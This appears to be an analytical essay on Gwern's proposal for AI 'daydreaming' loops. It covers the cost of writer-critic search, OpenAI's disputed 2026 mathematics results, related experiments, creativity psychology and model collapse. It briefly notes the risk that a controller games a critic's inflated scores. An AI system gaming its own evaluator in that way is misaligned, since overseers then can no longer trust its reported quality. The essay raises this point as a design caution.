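A person could also read the accepted ideas. Reading those accepted by the critic that recognises all 500 good ones would take about four years of full-time work at a minute per idea, or 17 hours for each good idea. That might be worthwhile for a scientific discovery, but only if the reader can recognise one in a minute.

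Storing the accepted ideas makes the problem much worse. After one pass through all the pairs, the original notes and the good ideas would make up only 2% of the store. Gwern counts on new combinations to keep the loop productive, but more than 99.9% of random pairs in the next pass would include at least one bad idea.

The search is also large compared with his ceiling of 20 background calls for each requested one. Under that ceiling, an organisation that makes a million requested model calls a month could make 20 million background calls a month. One pass needs 50 million calls to the writer and 50 million to the critic, so it would take five months. Ten times as many notes would form a hundred times as many pairs.

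### Breakthroughs without daydreaming

Gwern's premise that models had made no breakthrough is now out of date. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company shared a model's disproof of a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart in May 2026. The ten advances followed in August. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems the model had failed to solve.

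On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an internal model, covering 372 groups of results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough.

It is still uncertain how many of the manuscripts are correct. OpenAI withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI revised 14 more. About 42% of the main results have a formal version in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores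 y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

A Lean proof doesn't settle everything either. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the solution's Lean code does not match the written proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a solution, but a different one. In late October, OpenAI claimed further results, including one on the Yang-Mills theory of particle physics and its extensions. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit disputes what the company said about them in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*. One part, which OpenAI described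 as completing the Standard Model of particle physics, has no Higgs field, so he thinks it can't be about the Standard Model.

Even so, the premise holds only if nearly all of these results are wrong or trivial, and few of the critics claim that. The results also seem to have come from ordinary prompting. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every manuscript was one agent's response to one prompt, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Sutherland regards this as unverified until others can use the model. If OpenAI's account is true, a model can solve open problems without a daydreaming loop.

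But most of Gwern's argument concerns ideas that nobody would know to ask for, whereas OpenAI's model worked from a list of problems. A good list makes success far more likely than random pairing does. The 372 groups amount to about one for every eleven problems, though groups and problems may not correspond exactly. If one attempt in eleven succeeded, a critic with $a=0.9$ and $f=0.01$ would accept nine right answers for every wrong one. The same critic would accept more than a thousand bad ideas for every good one from the random pairs.

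It is not entirely clear who chose the problems. Infobae reports that several mathematicians told Scientific American they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, because these were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. They suggested that the model had generated these questions itself, and OpenAI did not respond to the magazine about this. If they are right, part of the work already resembles what Gwern had in mind.

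### Experiments close to the loop

Several projects have built parts of the loop. *ReMIND* (2026) describes a system in which a wake module answers a prompt at a temperature of 0 and a dream module generates ideas at temperatures of 1, 3 and 10, which make unlikely words much more common. A judge extracts a new idea from the dream module's output, and the wake module rewrites it as a coherent answer. The roles are close to Gwern's, but the process starts from a given prompt instead of two random memories.

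*Dreaming Is Not a Bug* (2026) describes a dream generator for companion chatbots. It runs at night or in idle periods, using patterns from earlier interactions, and its prompt tells the model not to stick to real facts. Running it offline is meant to keep invented material out of conversations with users. That separation would still be necessary if the system later stored the dreams as memories.

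*SCM* (2026) replaces Gwern's independent draws with random walks through a network of linked memories. In its example, one walk goes from "works in healthcare" through "studies anatomy" to "enjoys hiking". Such walks tend to link memories that already have something in common, which should raise the share of sensible pairs, but they rarely reach the distant ones that Gwern thinks may matter most. The system's benchmark covers only facts that users stated explicitly, so it provides no evidence that the new links are useful.

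The most relevant controlled test is *Interrupting the Loop* (2026). It gives a base model, which has had no training as an assistant, its own output as its next input, with no task. Changing the subject from time to time raised the scores for surprise and connection. The study took the median score from several judges from a different model family. This result supports drawing new material instead of letting a model continue from its own text, but the scores came from language models and did not measure usefulness. None of these four projects reports how many accepted ideas turn out to be valuable, which is the number Gwern's proposal most needs.

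### What psychologists proposed

Gwern's loop closely resembles an account of creative thought that the psychologist Donald Campbell published in 1960. Campbell argued that gains in knowledge require a source of variation, a consistent way to select among the variants, and a way to retain those selected. He called the variation "blind" because a thinker can't know in advance which variants will succeed, though they don't have to be random. Trying out ideas in the mind is quicker and safer than trying them in the world, but on his account the standards for selecting them come from the results of earlier trials in the world.

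The random draw, the critic and the store correspond to Campbell's three requirements. The critic's standards also come from real-world experience, since the model learned them from texts in which people recorded what had worked. But the loop never corrects those standards, so if the critic overrates schemes that involve volunteers, it will do so on every pass through the notes.

Flower and Hayes (1981) studied writing by having people think aloud as they composed. They described planning, putting ideas into words and reviewing as processes that a writer can start or interrupt at any time, not as stages in a fixed order. What writers discover while writing can also change their goals. WriteHERE comes closer to this than Re3 or AgentWrite, because its plan can change during writing. In the daydreaming loop, the writer's discoveries can change what it looks for next only through the store.

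Finke, Ward and Smith (1992) divided invention into generating and exploring. In the experiments they describe, people mentally combined a few simple shapes, such as a cone and a ring, into an interesting form, then had to interpret it as an object of a given kind, such as a toy or a piece of furniture. The inventor explores what a half-formed idea could be good for, then goes back and alters it. Gwern's critic gives a single score, with no chance to revise a promising but clumsy idea. A version closer to this theory would keep the minibus proposal for a few rounds while the model considered other uses for it.

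### A slow checker and a controller

Nye and colleagues (2021) based a system on another psychological distinction, between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. GPT-3 wrote candidates for the next sentence of a short story and translated them into formal statements. An ordinary program then checked these against a record of simple facts, such as where each person was, and rejected any sentence that contradicted it. For example, it would reject a sentence in which Mary picked up an apple in a room she had already left.

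In this arrangement, the critic doesn't share all of the writer's weaknesses, though a mistranslation by GPT-3 could still let an error through. The program can only find contradictions among the facts its designers chose to track, and it can't recognise a story worth reading. A daydreaming loop needs both abilities, and recognising a worthwhile story is much harder to program.

Chávez-Autor (2025), in *Artificial Creativity*, adds a controller to the writer and critic. He models the writer on the brain's default mode network and the critic on its central executive network, which handles goal-directed evaluation. The controller widens or narrows the search by changing the writer's temperature according to how the critic's scores compare with expectations.

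Chávez-Autor cites brain-imaging research that found that people who switched more between the two networks gave more original answers. In another study, feedback that strengthened the networks' joint activity increased originality. These studies are better evidence for alternating between inventing and judging than for Gwern's idle search, because the participants were working on creative tasks. Chávez-Autor treats the resemblance to the brain as only a functional analogy.

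His paper reports no new experiments but makes testable predictions. Removing the critic should make the ideas less useful at the same level of diversity, and fixing the temperature should reduce the diversity between runs. The weak point is that the controller depends on the critic, so if the critic overrates a certain kind of idea, the controller will respond to the inflated scores. Chávez-Autor recognises the risk of gaming the score and recommends using several different critics.

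Temperature may also be the wrong setting to control. In the telephone-game experiments, higher temperatures strengthened the attractors when a model rephrased a text. In program evolution, changing a prompt's wording can make an enormous difference even when the temperature stays the same.

### When a writer runs out of new forms

*Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) measured how much variety a model produces when nothing selects among its outputs. The model changed a small program that steers an agent through a grid, then changed the new version, and so on in a chain. Each chain accepted 300 valid changes, good or bad. The researchers counted distinct programs and distinct skeletons, which keep a program's structure but ignore details such as "left" or "right".

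They ran 150 chains with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, using 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs. For comparison, they ran a traditional method that replaces a random part of the program with randomly generated code.

| Method | Distinct programs in 300 steps | Distinct skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | About 270 | About 143 |
| "Includes exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
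| "Minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| "A small mutation applied" | 52 | 1.7 |

Each row for the model is an average over 30 chains. Most of the 50 wordings gave results like those in the lower rows. In 87% of the original chains, the model produced fewer than 20 skeletons, so more than 93% of its changes in those chains led to a skeleton it had already used. Some repetition is normal, since the random method also repeated skeletons in about half of its steps.

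Part of the difference may come from the model following instructions. A request for a small mutation is a good reason to leave the structure alone, while random replacement can change a large part of a program at once. But 300 small changes should still have led beyond one or two skeletons. The effect of wording was also hard to predict, since prompts with similar meanings could give very different results.

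The results also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 programs, all with the same skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs with 225 skeletons. These comparisons used only one chain for each model and prompt. The researchers also examined the programs' form, not their behavior, so programs with the same skeleton might behave quite differently.

Random draws protect the daydreaming loop from part of this problem, because each call starts with new material instead of the previous output. But the writer can still force every pair into the same few kinds of idea. For example, it might answer thousands of different pairs with "set up a shared service". As such ideas enter the store, the stored material also becomes more uniform.

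Training a model on the results would carry the loss into the next model. Researchers call this model collapse. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Han, Zhang and Yang, 2026) cites work by Shumailov and colleagues in which models deteriorated from one generation to the next when trained repeatedly on generated data.

Chance alone can cause such a loss. Suppose one text in 1,000 is about rural minibuses, and a new model trains on 1,000 texts written by the old one. Even if the old model writes about every topic at the right rate, the chance that none of those texts is about minibuses is $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%. A model trained on no texts about the topic can't pass it on. If every generation trains only on the output of the one before, the chance that the topic has disappeared by the fifth generation is about 73%. A critic that gives texts on the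 topic lower scores would speed this up.

Keeping the original texts in every training set prevents this loss. Gwern's plan to sell small models trained on daydreams doesn't require discarding those texts, so collapse is a risk of careless use but isn't inevitable.

### What people check their ideas against

People also learn by thinking without new information. Research that Han and colleagues cite found that students who explain worked examples to themselves solve later problems better. Physicists have also learned from thought experiments. A closed loop can likewise work out unnoticed consequences of the facts it already contains, which is largely what mathematics consists of.

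Han and colleagues argue that human thinking differs because perception and other people continually check it. The librarian could walk past the care home and notice that the minibus has no ramp. A colleague might tell her that its insurance covers only residents. Neither fact is in her notes, so scoring would not reveal it. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiment that isolates the effect of such checks, but language models' failures to correct themselves without outside feedback are consistent with the argument.

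Human imagination also does more than connect sentences. In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Buckner suggests treating a language model as a counterpart to inner speech and having it work alongside separate modules for memory, perception and imagination. One of his examples is a DeepMind system that played Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes through a maze. The system learned to predict the frames that would follow a move and used these predictions to plan. A daydreaming critic with such a simulator could test an idea's consequences instead of judging how convincing it sounds. This works only where someone can build an accurate simulator, and an inaccurate one would add its own errors.

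People also misjudge ideas, including ideas that reflect well on them. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, and other researchers at the company repeated the claim. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had only found existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the database of problems, explained that he lists a problem as "open" when he doesn't know of a solution himself. The claim soon mostly disappeared because other mathematicians could read it and object.

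That correction came from outside the group that made the mistake. A person thinking alone has some of the same weaknesses as a closed loop, and scientists compensate by having other people test their ideas.

### Building a loop that can be wrong safely

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that systems improved themselves most where they had the strongest checks. They rank formal verifiers highest and a model's assessment of itself lowest. This favours daydreaming about mathematics or code, where a program can test at least part of an idea. They also point out that a verifier can't determine which questions are worth answering. Even with a false-accept rate near zero, the loop could collect thousands of correct but pointless theorems.

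The choice of pairs is therefore as important as the critic. The librarian could draw one note from those about Sunday opening and the other from anywhere. If 100 notes concern Sunday opening, there would be about a million pairs instead of 50 million. Each pair would also be more likely to produce a useful link, but the loop would miss every idea about other subjects. Letting the writer answer "no useful link" would remove many of the remaining pairs before they reached the critic.

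Accepted ideas should stay in a separate list until they pass an outside check, and only then become notes that the program can draw. For scientific ideas, the GPT-5 episode suggests an easy first check: searching the literature for them. Each idea should also keep a record of the notes it came from, so that if one of those notes turns out to be wrong, a program can find and remove everything built on it.

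Measuring the critic's false-accept rate is easier here than in most pipelines because nearly all random pairs are worthless, so almost any random sample can serve as a set of bad examples. If the critic accepts 100 of 10,000 ideas from random pairs, a person can read those 100 in an afternoon. If few of them are good, the false-accept rate is about 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 is harder, because it takes about 300,000 bad ideas with no false accepts to support that claim with 95% confidence.

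The critic's rate of accepting good ideas is harder to measure because good examples are rare. Developers could split known discoveries into the two facts that led to them and see whether the loop recovers the connection. But any famous discovery is probably in the model's training data, so the test would need recent ones that are not.
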